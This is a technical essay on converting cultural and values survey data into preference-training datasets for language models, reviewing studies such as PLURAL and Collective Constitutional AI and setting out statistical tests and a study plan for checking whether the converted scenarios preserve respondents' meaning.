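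Training reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), while telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%. The test was fairly demanding because GLOBE's questions and respondents differed from those in the survey used for training. Scores for humane orientation got worse, and those for gender equality hardly changed, perhaps because the model's earlier safety training discouraged less egalitarian answers.

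Most of the improvement may not be specific to the country. India's error fell from 1.304 points to 0.943, but the real profiles of two countries differ by only 0.494 on average. The Indian copy is therefore still almost twice as far from India as one country typically is from another.

The five copies are also very similar to each other, differing by 0.089 on average, which is 18% of the difference between the real countries. If another country's copy is 0.089 away from the Indian copy, its error for India can't be more than 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032. That is 0.272 lower than the untrained model's error, or about three quarters of the improvement from training on Indian data. This is a rough estimate, because the Indian copy could be further from the others than average, but it suggests that a copy trained on Japanese or Brazilian answers would have looked like a success in India too.

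The training method explains part of the similarity. When Agarwal and colleagues trained copies only to imitate the preferred answers, the copies kept 23% of the difference between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The triplets therefore contain more information about countries than the copies learned through DPO.

Agarwal and colleagues compared PLURAL with data made by running the same pipeline on PersonaHub, a collection of invented character descriptions. They used the descriptions that contained the string "india", which, taken literally, would also match "Indiana". With about 5,000 examples each, the personas reduced the error by 7.0% and PLURAL by 18.1%. This is good evidence that something in the survey helps more than just any text about Indians would. But the survey supplied both the topics and the answers, and the comparison can't separate their effects.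 Giving the model the same questions and demographic details with made-up answers would have isolated what the respondents contributed.

In blind comparisons with the untrained model, human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan picked the PLURAL copy's answer as more typical of their country about 66% of the time (72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could have been chance). A second group compared the PLURAL copy with a model trained on choices that Zhang and colleagues had collected directly from annotators. They picked the PLURAL copy's answer 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The two groups had 176 evaluators in total.

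The result for India is probably the best evidence in favour of PLURAL, since the rival model had about three times as many training examples, all from real choices. However, the test suited PLURAL because its triplets are dilemmas about values, like the GLOBE questions, whereas the rival's data came from annotators choosing between replies to their own requests. Evaluators also saw only prompts from the 36 on which the two models' automated scores differed most.

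Evaluators sometimes liked an answer for its cultural details rather than the values it expressed. One called an answer "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion. That detail probably didn't come from a survey answer.

Evaluators judged what is typical of their country, which isn't the same as what they would choose. Agarwal and colleagues also asked which answer fitted the evaluator's own values, but set those replies aside because the sample was too small and unrepresentative to describe a country. That is a fair reason not to estimate national values from the replies, but they could still have shown how often people want an assistant to follow their country's typical values. One Japanese evaluator, for example, wrote that Japanese society prizes harmony but that they personally valued individual expression more.

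### Survey answers and stories about norms

Another approach is to train on the survey questions themselves, without scenarios. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for ten cultures in *From Surveys to Narratives*, training a separate copy of a model for each. They then used more than 68,000 texts to test whether the copies could recognise offensive posts in each culture's languages.

Survey training helped the raw version of Llama but not the instruction-tuned version, the kind that people chat with. It seems to have helped mainly by teaching the raw version to answer in the required format. Copies trained on one culture's survey answers also didn't do best on that culture's texts. For example, almost every copy improved on the Spanish texts, wherever its survey answers came from.

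Adilazuarda and colleagues then added other material, including NormAd, a collection of short situations that illustrate local norms, such as how to treat older people at a formal gathering. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine how many of the offensive posts a model finds with how often the posts it flags are actually offensive.

| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
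| Survey only | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| NormAd only | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Survey and NormAd | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| Survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Situations made a big difference for Llama and almost none for the other two models. Even for Llama, training on NormAd alone produced most of the gain. Adding the survey data mainly prevented damage to other abilities. On a test of general knowledge, Llama scored 19.6 after training on NormAd alone and 50.4 after training on both, probably because training on NormAd alone had made it worse at following instructions.

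The study also measured how distinct the copies were. For each culture, Adilazuarda and colleagues divided the score of that culture's copy by the best score of any copy, then averaged the ten results. If the Korean copy scores 36 on Korean texts and the best copy scores 40, Korea contributes 0.9. Adding NormAd to the survey raised this measure from 0.76 to 0.89 for Llama, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.92 to 0.94 for Qwen. With all three sources, it fell back to 0.76 for Llama and fell below the survey-only figures for Gemma and Qwen.

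Ten identical copies would count as perfectly distinctive on this measure, because they would all get the same score on each culture's texts and every ratio would be 1. Qwen's high figures may therefore just mean that its copies barely differ. The evidence for Llama is better, because after NormAd was added, each culture's own copy more often ranked near the top on that culture's texts.

So a model can learn things from concrete situations that it doesn't learn from ratings. But the study supports training on scenarios more than converting surveys into them, because the NormAd situations describe norms and don't come from respondents' answers.

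### Changing a judgment by changing a rating

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested transfer more directly. They wrote 594 statements about Schwartz's ten basic values, including one about aiming high and working hard, and had three models rate each statement from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a copy to rate that value's statements 1 and keep its other ratings unchanged. They trained a control copy the same way, but with no ratings changed.

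The main test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value it concerned and the verdict that value favoured. Two people checked 290 of these labels and found them mostly reasonable.

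Nie and colleagues calculated the shift by adding the rise in the probability of the expected verdict to the fall in the probability of the opposite one. If the expected verdict is "wrong" and it rises from 20% to 30% while "not wrong" falls from 60% to 50%, the shift is 20 points. The probability that moved from one verdict to the other is therefore only about half the reported shift.

| Model | Fall in ratings of new statements | Shift in verdicts, trained on ratings | Shift in verdicts, trained with DPO |
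|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 10.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.57 | 18.5 | 0.3 |

All three models learned the new ratings about equally well, but their verdicts changed by very different amounts. A developer who tested only the ratings would have missed this difference. Five values transferred from ratings to verdicts in every model, but lowering conformity moved verdicts slightly in the wrong direction in all three, and lowering power worked clearly only in Llama.

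Nie and colleagues traced conformity's failure to transfer partly to the wording of its statements. About three quarters of them contained words like "follow", "obey" or "rules", while statements about other values more often named an action. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements as actions, the shift became positive in all three models, though it stayed below 4 points. Rewriting the statements for three other values in the opposite way weakened their transfer. In Qwen, the shift for universalism went from 14.6 points in the intended direction to 11.8 points in the wrong one.

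Some of the rewrites probably changed the meaning of the survey items, though they were supposed to keep it. For example, "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies" became a statement that clear personal goals are important for staying motivated. The original is about choosing one's own goals, which is what self-direction means, but someone could agree with the rewrite and be happy for a teacher to set their goals. The weaker transfer may therefore be partly due to rewrites that expressed the values less strongly, a risk whenever a language model rewords survey items.

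The poor results for DPO matter because DPO is the usual way to train on converted data. But the pairs in this experiment were opposing statements about a value, not two pieces of advice, so converted scenarios wouldn't necessarily fail too. Raising a value's ratings to 6 had much less effect than lowering them to 1. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room to raise them.

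In a second test, the models played text adventures that award points and record harmful acts. For every model, copies with a low rating for achievement scored fewer points, which makes sense because the games are about achieving things. A low rating for power had mixed effects, and Llama gained more power and committed more violations. The statements about power described legitimate influence and reputation, while the games counted things like domination, so "power" meant mostly different things in the two. Scenarios written from a one-word value often have the same fault.

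### How training exaggerates a majority

PLURAL's copies became more alike than the countries they represent. Ordinary training can also produce the opposite problem, by making small differences of opinion enormous. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the formula behind this. If training runs to its limit, then

new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap)

Here the odds are how often the model gives one answer compared with the other. The gap is the difference between the two answers' scores, and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer. Agarwal and colleagues used a DPO setting that corresponds to β = 10.

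We can apply this to the religion item, assuming that each respondent casts one vote on a single shared pair and that the model starts out giving both answers equally often.

| Country | Respondents on the religious side | Religious answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 99% | almost 100% |
| United States | 57% | 95% |
| Germany | 39% | 1% |

The German minority almost disappears, and the United States comes to look like Morocco. Real training stops well before this limit, and PLURAL gave each respondent their own scenarios, so its copies didn't behave this way. But training still pushes in the same direction whenever people disagree about a pair.

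Dierking and colleagues also tested what happens to users who hold the other view. Their scenarios closely resemble converted survey items. Each is an everyday decision with two options, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism. They trained three models towards one side at a time. The models soon chose that side in nearly all new scenarios, including on topics left out of the training.

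With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly called for it, mostly because they could no longer identify which option matched the requested value. A German Muslim who tells such a model that Eid matters more to him than Easter might therefore still get advice that suits the majority. Extra training in identifying which option expresses which value restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default choices mostly unchanged.

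Training on survey answers without any scenarios has similar effects. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models predict how World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries would answer, based on short descriptions of their background and values. Training one large model on other survey questions raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the standard deviation of its predictions was only half that of the real answers. For Nigeria it was 11% of the real value, compared with 70 to 87% for Western countries.

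Some loss of spread is normal, because a short description can't explain everything about a person and even the best single guesses will vary less than people do. If that were the only cause, sampling answers from the model's own probabilities should restore the missing variety. Ziaei tried this, and the spread rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 of the human figure, because the model had come to put far too much probability on its top guesses.

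Another cause, besides converting survey data, is the ordinary instruction training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the same study, this training had already cut the spread from 1.22 to 0.59 times the human figure. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), model families differ in which stage reduces variety most, and further fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to the right level. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists half a dozen proposed remedies, including changes to DPO itself.

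One of these remedies, from Dierking and colleagues, is to fix in advance how often each view should appear in a model's answers, and then improve the answers within that constraint. Survey percentages are a natural source for those frequencies, but the usual ways of turning survey answers into labels discard the percentages. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, for example, trains a model to predict a group's median rating on 94 survey questions. The American median for Q6 is "rather important", which fewer than a quarter of Americans chose.

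### Public votes as rules for a judge

In Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. A language model then applied those rules to pairs of answers to produce training data. The people who voted did not have to say what they value in their own lives, so nobody had to infer from, say, a person's religious devotion what that person would want from an assistant.

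In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 adults voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about AI and could add their own. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but included only people with some familiarity with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

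The votes revealed two groups with different opinions. To choose statements that both accepted, Huang, Liao and colleagues multiplied the share of agreement in one group by the share in the other and kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement with 85% support in both groups would just miss the cut-off (0.7225), and one with 100% in one group and 70% in the other would also fail (0.70). The cut-off protects minorities from rules they dislike, but it also removes the questions on which people differ. For example, it removed statements that put the common good before individual liberty as well as statements that did the reverse.

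The surviving statements still needed converting. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This small change in wording turns a minimum into a maximum. Someone can want a respectful chatbot and still prefer a blunt answer to a very polite one. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the project, says that the team considered keeping each statement word for word and asking which response fitted it best, but decided against it because they knew that the "Choose the response" style worked in training.

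The team also merged similar statements, so an idea counted the same whether one person or many had suggested it. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles. Some are clear, such as the one on accessibility for people with disabilities, but others, like choosing the response with "the most good qualities", leave nearly all the interpretation to the model that applies them. Huang, Liao and colleagues didn't ask participants what to do when two principles conflict, so that was left to the model too.

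They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability. In its post, Anthropic calls the difference in bias small and says it was the only clear one.

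On political survey questions, the public's model gave answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political range, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang, Liao and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with principles about impartiality. If so, the drop is hardly a failure, since the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot and presumably didn't want it to share their politics. The model would still have lost points on a test like the one for PLURAL, which gives higher scores to models that resemble a population.

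Nobody checked whether the model followed the principles in general, or whether the participants would have agreed with its choices between answers. Anthropic also says that using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with any of the prompts. For instance, a principle about disability can't teach a model much if none of the prompts involves disabled people. In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

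## How to test whether a conversion preserves meaning

Almost any converted dataset will pass if its builders read a sample and ask whether it looks right. At least five stricter tests exist, ranging from an afternoon's sorting task to a study that follows people for weeks. Each can miss serious faults, so it helps to know how a bad dataset could pass it.

### Blind matching

In blind matching, raters read a scenario and its two options, then pick the survey item it came from out of a list. For the holiday scenario, the list might contain the importance of religion, the importance of work, respect for authority, national pride and "none of these".

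Psychologists already do this with questionnaire statements. Anderson and Gerbing proposed two scores for it in 1991:

share correct = n_c / N

margin = (n_c − n_o) / N

Here N is the number of raters, n_c is the number who chose the true source, and n_o is the number who chose the most popular wrong source. If 60 of 100 raters correctly choose religion for the holiday scenario and 30 choose respect for authority, the share correct is .60 and the margin is .30. The most popular wrong answer also suggests what to fix.

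*Content Validation Guidelines* (Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues, 2019) bases its benchmarks for a good score on tests of 112 scales from four leading journals in management and applied psychology. Groups of about 100 lay raters, paid two dollars each, sorted each scale's statements among its own definition and two related ones. The median share correct was .82 and the median margin was .63. The worst scale scored .24, lower than random sorting would give.

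These scores depend heavily on the rivals. A share of .80 was among the best fifth of results when scales correlated strongly with their rivals, but in the second-lowest fifth when they correlated weakly. A builder could get an excellent score for the holiday scenario by listing Q6 next to items about immigration and pollution. The list should instead contain items that a careful reader could confuse with the source. Some scenarios should also appear without their true source, for the same reason that the STAR researchers shuffled their statements. A rater who never answers "none of these" for those scenarios is probably choosing whatever seems closest.

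Colquitt and colleagues say their benchmarks don't cover forced choices or situational judgment tests, and they suspect experts would judge those formats better than lay raters would. The method also can't detect missing content. Ten scenarios about holidays and prayer rooms might all match Q6 but leave out private prayer, belief and comfort in grief, which may be most of what respondents had in mind.

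Blind matching tests whether a scenario is about the right subject, but not whether its responses are labeled correctly. Swapping "preferred" and "rejected" throughout the dataset wouldn't change the scores. Raters may also just be matching the word "religious" in the scenario to the word "religion" in the item.

### Why raters can agree while kappa is near zero

Builders often report how far their raters agreed, and the figures can seem to contradict each other. When Dang and colleagues had their scenarios checked, pairs of raters agreed on 85% or more of their judgments, but Cohen's kappa was close to zero. Kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance if each passed scenarios at their usual rate:

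κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each judge 90% of scenarios correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (.9² + .1²) however many scenarios are faulty. But kappa changes a great deal:

| Faulty scenarios | Each rater passes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
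|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 50% | .64 |
| 2% | 88% | 82% | 79% | .12 |

The raters are equally good in both rows. When nearly all the scenarios are sound, most rejections are mistakes, and independent mistakes rarely fall on the same scenario. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless. But careless raters who pass almost everything would also show high agreement and a low kappa, so a builder can't tell from these two figures whether the raters were careful.

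In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) had trouble measuring how well raters agreed about a situational judgment test for language models that play police officers. They reported both kappa and the average distance between raters' scores. The distance was useful for realism, which the human experts rated at 3.83 out of 5 on average and a GPT model rated at 5.00. But on several criteria, the experts and the model gave all 30 scenarios a 5. The distance is then zero, and the paper lists kappa as 1.00, although kappa is undefined in this case because its formula divides zero by zero.

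A better test is to plant faulty scenarios among the real ones. If about half the scenarios raters see are faulty, kappa becomes informative, and the builder can count how many faulty scenarios the raters caught and how many sound ones they rejected. Some of the planted faults should be subtle, such as a scenario about a person's own priorities when the survey item is about the country's.

### Reverse inference

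In reverse inference, a reader sees the scenario and the preferred option and tries to work out how the respondent answered the survey item.

The reader must not see any demographic details. PLURAL's writer saw each respondent's profile and could include details from it, so a reader could guess "religion is very important" from a Moroccan name. Agarwal and colleagues removed language as a clue by generating everything in English, but names, cities, currencies and food can also reveal the country, and might have done so for PLURAL's country classifier.

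In a stricter version, the writer converts the same profile twice, once with the real survey answer and once with the opposite one. If readers make the same guess both times, the writer was probably following the profile and ignoring the answer.

The results need a baseline. Someone who guessed "very important" for every Moroccan would be right 89% of the time without reading anything. We can adjust for this with

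skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A reader who is right about 90% of Moroccans has a skill of only .09, while one who is right about 50% of Americans has a skill of .25. It is simpler to draw equal numbers of respondents from each of the four codes. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a reader who can always tell which side the person was on, but not how strongly they felt, scores 50%. That is the score to expect when the conversion cuts the scale at its midpoint.

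A bad dataset can score well on this test. If the preferred answer begins "Since your faith matters so much to you", anyone can recover the code. Readers could also easily tell that the Brazilian woman in the strike example said she would never join an unofficial strike, but this doesn't show whether she would give that advice after two accidents. And if one language model both writes and reads the scenarios, it may assume in both roles that devout people defend the official holidays, which would make the Muslim employee's label easy to decode but wrong.

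### Minimal edits

A minimal edit changes one detail of a scenario and leaves everything else alone. Some edits should affect people's choices and others shouldn't.

Suppose a scenario describes a company that is considering replacing fixed religious holidays with elective ones. Of the people who call religion important, 70% oppose the change, compared with 50% of everyone else. An edited version of the scenario has a fixed summer shutdown in place of the religious holidays. If the figures are now 69% and 50%, the original gap had very little to do with religion. Perhaps the religious respondents are older, or more attached to existing arrangements. Another edit could reverse the status quo, so that the company already has elective holidays and is considering fixed religious ones. Someone who opposes both this change and the original one may simply dislike change.

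Renaming the manager or swapping the order of the options should make no difference. Yost and colleagues produced edits systematically by breaking 20 expert-written scenarios into attributes such as urgency, threat level, ambiguity, authority relationships and time of day, then having a language model write new versions with different values. A builder could make a similar list for family or workplace scenarios and change one attribute at a time.

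The test needs more people than one might expect. To detect a 20-point gap that disappears after an edit, a builder has to compare four groups (two survey answers, two versions). With choices near an even split, a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

n = (2.8 / 0.20)² = 196 people

or nearly 800 in total. The same 800 people can judge one version each of a dozen different scenarios, though. Showing each person both versions would need fewer people, but then the builder must allow for those who would have changed their answer anyway. In Huang and colleagues' study, people who saw the same dilemma twice in one session gave a different answer about three times in ten.

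Passing this test shows that a detail matters, but not that the label is right. Mentioning religion may change the Catholic employee's choice in one direction and the Muslim employee's in the other. The builder will also test only the edits they think of. Someone who has never worked in a hospital may not think to change who has to cover Christmas.

### Simulated respondents as a cheap screen

Language models can simulate survey respondents for a few cents each, so researchers may be tempted to use them before or instead of paying people. The best evidence on using them this way comes from *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (Lim, Song and colleagues, 2025).

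Lim and colleagues used language models to write four times as many questionnaire statements as they needed, then had 500 simulated respondents rate them. Each simulated respondent had a short persona, a strong commitment to the trait and a "mediator", meaning a characteristic that might stop the trait from producing the expected answer. For example, an extravert who already has plenty of friends may not enjoy social events. They kept the statements whose ratings correlated best with the official questionnaire across all the simulated respondents, then checked the selection against real answers from about 77 people per survey.

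The table shows the average correlation, among real people, between the selected statements and the official score for the same trait.

| Method of selection | Big Five personality traits | Schwartz values | Character strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .546 | .258 | .492 |
| A language model's ratings of the statements | .599 | .332 | .561 |
| Simulated respondents (best version) | .632 | .347 | .586 |
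| Best possible selection | .690 | .432 | .658 |
| Official statements | .657 | .605 | .765 |

Simulation clearly beats random selection but only slightly beats asking a model to rate how good the statements are. Even that advantage is a little overstated, because the best way of generating mediators was different for values than for the other two questionnaires, and a builder has to choose a method in advance. The method that did best for personality and character strengths scored .313 for values, which is worse than the model's simple ratings.

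The generated statements also did worst on values. Even a perfect selection would have reached only .432, far below the official statements. Part of that gap is artificial, because each official statement counts towards the score it is compared with. Four unrelated statements would each correlate at .5 with their own average. But this overlap doesn't explain why the generated statements did so much worse on values than on personality, and builders want to convert values.

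Simulated people built from real demographic details did poorly. For personality, they selected slightly worse statements than random selection did (.516). This is a reason not to test a converted dataset on a model told to act as, say, a 46-year-old Irishman with a degree.

The situational judgment test from Yost and colleagues gives less support to simulation, because no humans took it. The simulated officers' answers to personality statements correlated at .25 to .35 with their scenario choices, a range Yost and colleagues treat as typical evidence of validity. The officers' scores were also very stable when the test was repeated, but a model can produce stable scores by playing a stereotype consistently.

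Lim and colleagues recommend using their method to narrow a large pool, then having people inspect what remains. For converted scenarios, the mediators may be more useful than the scores. If a model lists reasons a devout person might support elective holidays, "celebrates Eid" should be near the top. If several common reasons like this one reverse the expected choice, the scenario needs rewriting before anyone pays respondents to read it. A dataset could still pass the whole screen if the writer, the simulated respondents and the judge share a blind spot.

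### Asking the same people for both answers

A respondent study gives the same people the survey items and the scenarios in separate sessions. The sessions should be a couple of weeks apart so that people don't choose an option just to match their earlier ratings. Some questions should appear twice to show how often people answer the same question differently.

We can think of each choice as a sum of parts:

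choice = average + person + scenario + person-by-scenario + noise

The choice is coded as 1 for the religious option and 0 for the other. The variances of the parts add up to the total variance. The shares below are invented.

| Part | Example | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Some people choose the religious option more often than others in all kinds of scenario | 15% |
| Scenario | Almost everyone takes a free day for a festival, and few refuse a promotion | 25% |
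| Person-by-scenario | The Muslim employee usually favours religion but wants elective holidays | 35% |
| Noise | Someone answers the same scenario differently a week later | 25% |

A general item like Q6 can help predict mainly the person part. The builder can learn the scenario part from how many people choose each option, but predicting the person-by-scenario part requires more information, such as the respondent's denomination.

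Two correlations are enough to separate the parts that differ between people. If everyone answers the same scenario twice, the two sets of answers correlate at (15 + 35) / (15 + 35 + 25), or .67. Answers to two different scenarios correlate at 15 / 75, or .20. The scenario part doesn't appear in either figure because everyone faces the same scenarios. The drop from .67 to .20 comes from people reacting differently to particular scenarios. (Treating a choice between two options as a number is accurate enough for planning, but a mixed logistic model is better for the final analysis.)

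In Yost and colleagues' data from simulated police officers, the scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variance and the average effect of the persona for only 3.8%. They argue that the remaining 57.3% isn't just noise, in which case much of it probably comes from personas reacting differently to particular scenarios. Real people may differ more consistently than these personas, but a builder shouldn't assume that consistent differences between people will explain much of the variance.

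### How many scenarios, and how strong a link

The correlation between two scenarios, ρ, also determines how many scenarios a study needs. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a score that adds up k of them:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the scenarios for an item have an average correlation of ρ = 0.2 with each other, the reliability of their combined score is .43 with three scenarios, .56 with five, .71 with ten and .83 with twenty. The Vietnamese study used three per item, so some of its weak results may only reflect noisy scores.

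The formula assumes that the scenarios are interchangeable samples of the same subject. PLURAL's writer produced five triplets for each question group in a single call. Scenarios written together may share a setting or a slant, which would raise the correlation between them and make the total look more reliable than it is. Comparing scenarios from separate calls, or from different writers, gives a better estimate of ρ.

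Noisy measures also make the link between item and scenarios look weaker than it is. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of item × reliability of scenarios)

Suppose that Q6 has a reliability of .60, estimated by asking it twice, and that the score from five scenarios has a reliability of .56. An observed correlation of .35 then implies a correlation of .35 / √(.60 × .56), or about .6, between what the two measure. That is substantial, but the scenarios could still measure a lot that the item doesn't. Correcting for unreliability also magnifies uncertainty. With 65 respondents, the corrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .2 to .9, even if we knew the reliabilities exactly.

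The corrected figure answers a question about content, and builders shouldn't use it to describe their labels. Training data contains the noisy answer to a single item and a label for a single scenario. In this example, the correlation between the two is

.6 × √(.60 × .20) = .21

If people split evenly on the scenario and the builder divides the item's responses at the middle, the rough rule from the personality tests gives labels that are right about 58% of the time. So a dataset can have a corrected correlation of .6 and labels that are not much more accurate than chance.

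Correlations also ignore overall levels. In a hard scenario like the promotion, the survey answer can help predict the choice even though most labels for religious people are wrong, so the study should report label accuracy separately for each survey answer. If the study covers several countries, it also needs something like vignette equivalence before anyone compares the countries.

### Checking that a scenario follows its own item

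A scenario about religion can correlate with Q6 because both reflect something else, such as respect for authority. To rule this out, the study has to measure several values in both formats. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out the design. (This is the same Donald Campbell who explained LaPiere's hotels.)

They point out that every test combines a trait with a method, and people's scores reflect both. Their design measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations. Here is an invented example for converted items:

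| | Religion scenarios | Work scenarios | Authority scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion item | **.35** | .10 | .30 |
| Work item | .08 | **.28** | .12 |
| Authority item | .38 | .11 | **.33** |

Campbell and Fiske list four requirements. The correlations on the diagonal, between two measures of the same trait, should be clearly above zero. Each should be higher than the others in its row and column. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, such as the correlation between religion scenarios and authority scenarios. Finally, the traits should correlate with one another in much the same pattern whichever methods are used.

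The work scenarios meet the second requirement. The religion scenarios don't, because they follow the authority item (.38) more closely than their own (.35). A builder who looked only at the diagonal would have thought religion was the best conversion of the three. Something like this happened with the compliance scenarios in Li and colleagues' personality test.

Real tests often fail. In one study that Campbell and Fiske describe, 57 people's attitudes to their father and their boss correlated at .64 when an interview measured both. Much of that correlation probably came from the interview method, because attitudes to the boss in the interview correlated at −.10 with attitudes to the boss on a checklist of traits. The .64 is therefore weak evidence of a general attitude to authority. If one language model writes all the scenarios in the same style, they may also correlate because of how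 they were written rather than what they measure.

Yost and colleagues found a related fault they call trait bleed, in which one response option expresses several traits. They had a language model rate how well each option fitted its intended trait and rewrite any that scored below 5 out of 5. That may help, but only testing with respondents can show whether it worked. The 1959 design is still in use, and Marsh and colleagues have recently extended it with latent correlations, which account for measurement error.

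Even a study that passes all these checks is limited to the people who took part. If it includes hardly any Muslims, the holiday labels may look fine even if they are wrong for Muslims.

### Behaviour and considered judgment

The most expensive test checks whether a scenario choice is the right target. For a few scenarios, the builder can find a real decision that matches the scenario. An employer planning a vote on elective holidays, for example, might let researchers survey its staff beforehand. As with the vignette studies, a match between the survey answers and the vote would be encouraging, but a mismatch could be due to cost, habit or prejudice.

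Considered judgment is easier to arrange. The researchers go back to some respondents, give them the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, and ask which option they would want an assistant to recommend. Suppose the label matched the first choice for 60% of people, and 90% of those people keep that choice after reflection. Of the other 40%, suppose 30% switch to the option that the label favoured. Then

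labels endorsed = .60 × .90 + .40 × .30 = 66%

first choices endorsed = .60 × .90 + .40 × .70 = 82%

In this case the labels are somewhat better than they first looked, but asking people directly still works much better.

Whoever writes the arguments can push people towards the dataset's labels, so a bad dataset could pass the test. People with opposing views should write the arguments for each side, and a comparison group should answer again without reading any arguments. Otherwise, researchers may mistake persuasion or a wish to seem consistent for reflection.

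### A worked study plan

A builder who wants to convert 12 survey items for one country could reasonably write 20 scenarios per item, find the weak ones with blind matching, reverse inference, minimal edits and simulated respondents, and keep the best ten.

The builder then recruits 500 people, expecting about 400 to finish. The sample should include plenty of people from religious and ethnic minorities, even if that exceeds their share of the population. In the first session, everyone answers the 12 items. Two weeks later, they answer 60 scenarios, five per item. Half the sample gets one set of five for each item, and half gets the other. After another two weeks, they repeat the items and 12 of the scenarios. Some people should do the scenarios before the items, to check for order effects. The scenarios should include an "about the same" option, which shows where a forced choice would mislead.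 When Taubenfeld and colleagues offered one, people used it for only 7% of their answers, so it loses little data.

With 400 people, an observed correlation of .35 has a margin of error of about .09. Each scenario gets 200 answers, so the estimated accuracy of its labels has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. For an item's five scenarios together, the margin is about 3 points.

The builder should write down the pass criteria before collecting any data. These are judgment calls, but the following seem reasonable:

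- In blind matching, at least 75% of raters choose the right item from a list of close rivals, with a margin of at least .50.
- In reverse inference, readers identify the correct side of the scale at least 80% of the time, including when the writer received an answer that is unusual for the person's demographic group.
- Removing the value from a scenario at least halves the gap between people who endorse it and people who don't.
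- The corrected correlation between item and scenarios is at least .5, and the scenarios correlate with their own item more than with any of the other 11.
- At least 65% of labels match people's choices overall, and at least 55% do on each side of the scale.

The last criterion is demanding. By the rough estimates, only Li and colleagues' scenarios for self-consciousness and gregariousness would have reached 65%. Fixing the criteria in advance matters because a builder with a dozen items and several statistics can nearly always find something that looks like success. Dang and colleagues, for example, counted an item as supported if it passed either of two tests.

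What to do with a weak item depends on how it failed. If raters can't match the scenarios to their source item, the scenarios are probably badly written, and the builder can rewrite them. Schmitz and Storey (2021), in *Empirical Test Guidelines for Content Validity*, recommend repeating tests of content until the items pass. Each round needs new raters, since earlier raters have learned what the builder is looking for. If the scenarios are clearly about the right subject but people's choices are only weakly related to their survey answers, rewriting is less likely to help, and the builder should consider dropping the item.

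An item that predicts choices weakly but in the right direction may only need softer labels. Instead of marking option A as simply preferred, the builder gives it a probability q, estimated from the study, and trains the model to minimise

loss = −q ln P(A) − (1 − q) ln P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to A or B being the preferred answer. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then ln(q / (1 − q)). If 68% of people who said "very important" chose the religious option, their pairs get a gap of about 0.75. If 54% of those who said "rather important" chose it, theirs get 0.16. This restores some of the difference in degree that a midpoint cut throws away, and it keeps the model from learning a strong preference from weak evidence. It only works if the people in the study resemble the original survey respondents, though, and it won't help the Muslim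 employee unless the study estimates q separately for people like him.

For the remaining items, the best option is to ask people directly. With 400 people and 60 scenarios each, the study will already have collected 24,000 choices, which a builder can train on without converting anything.
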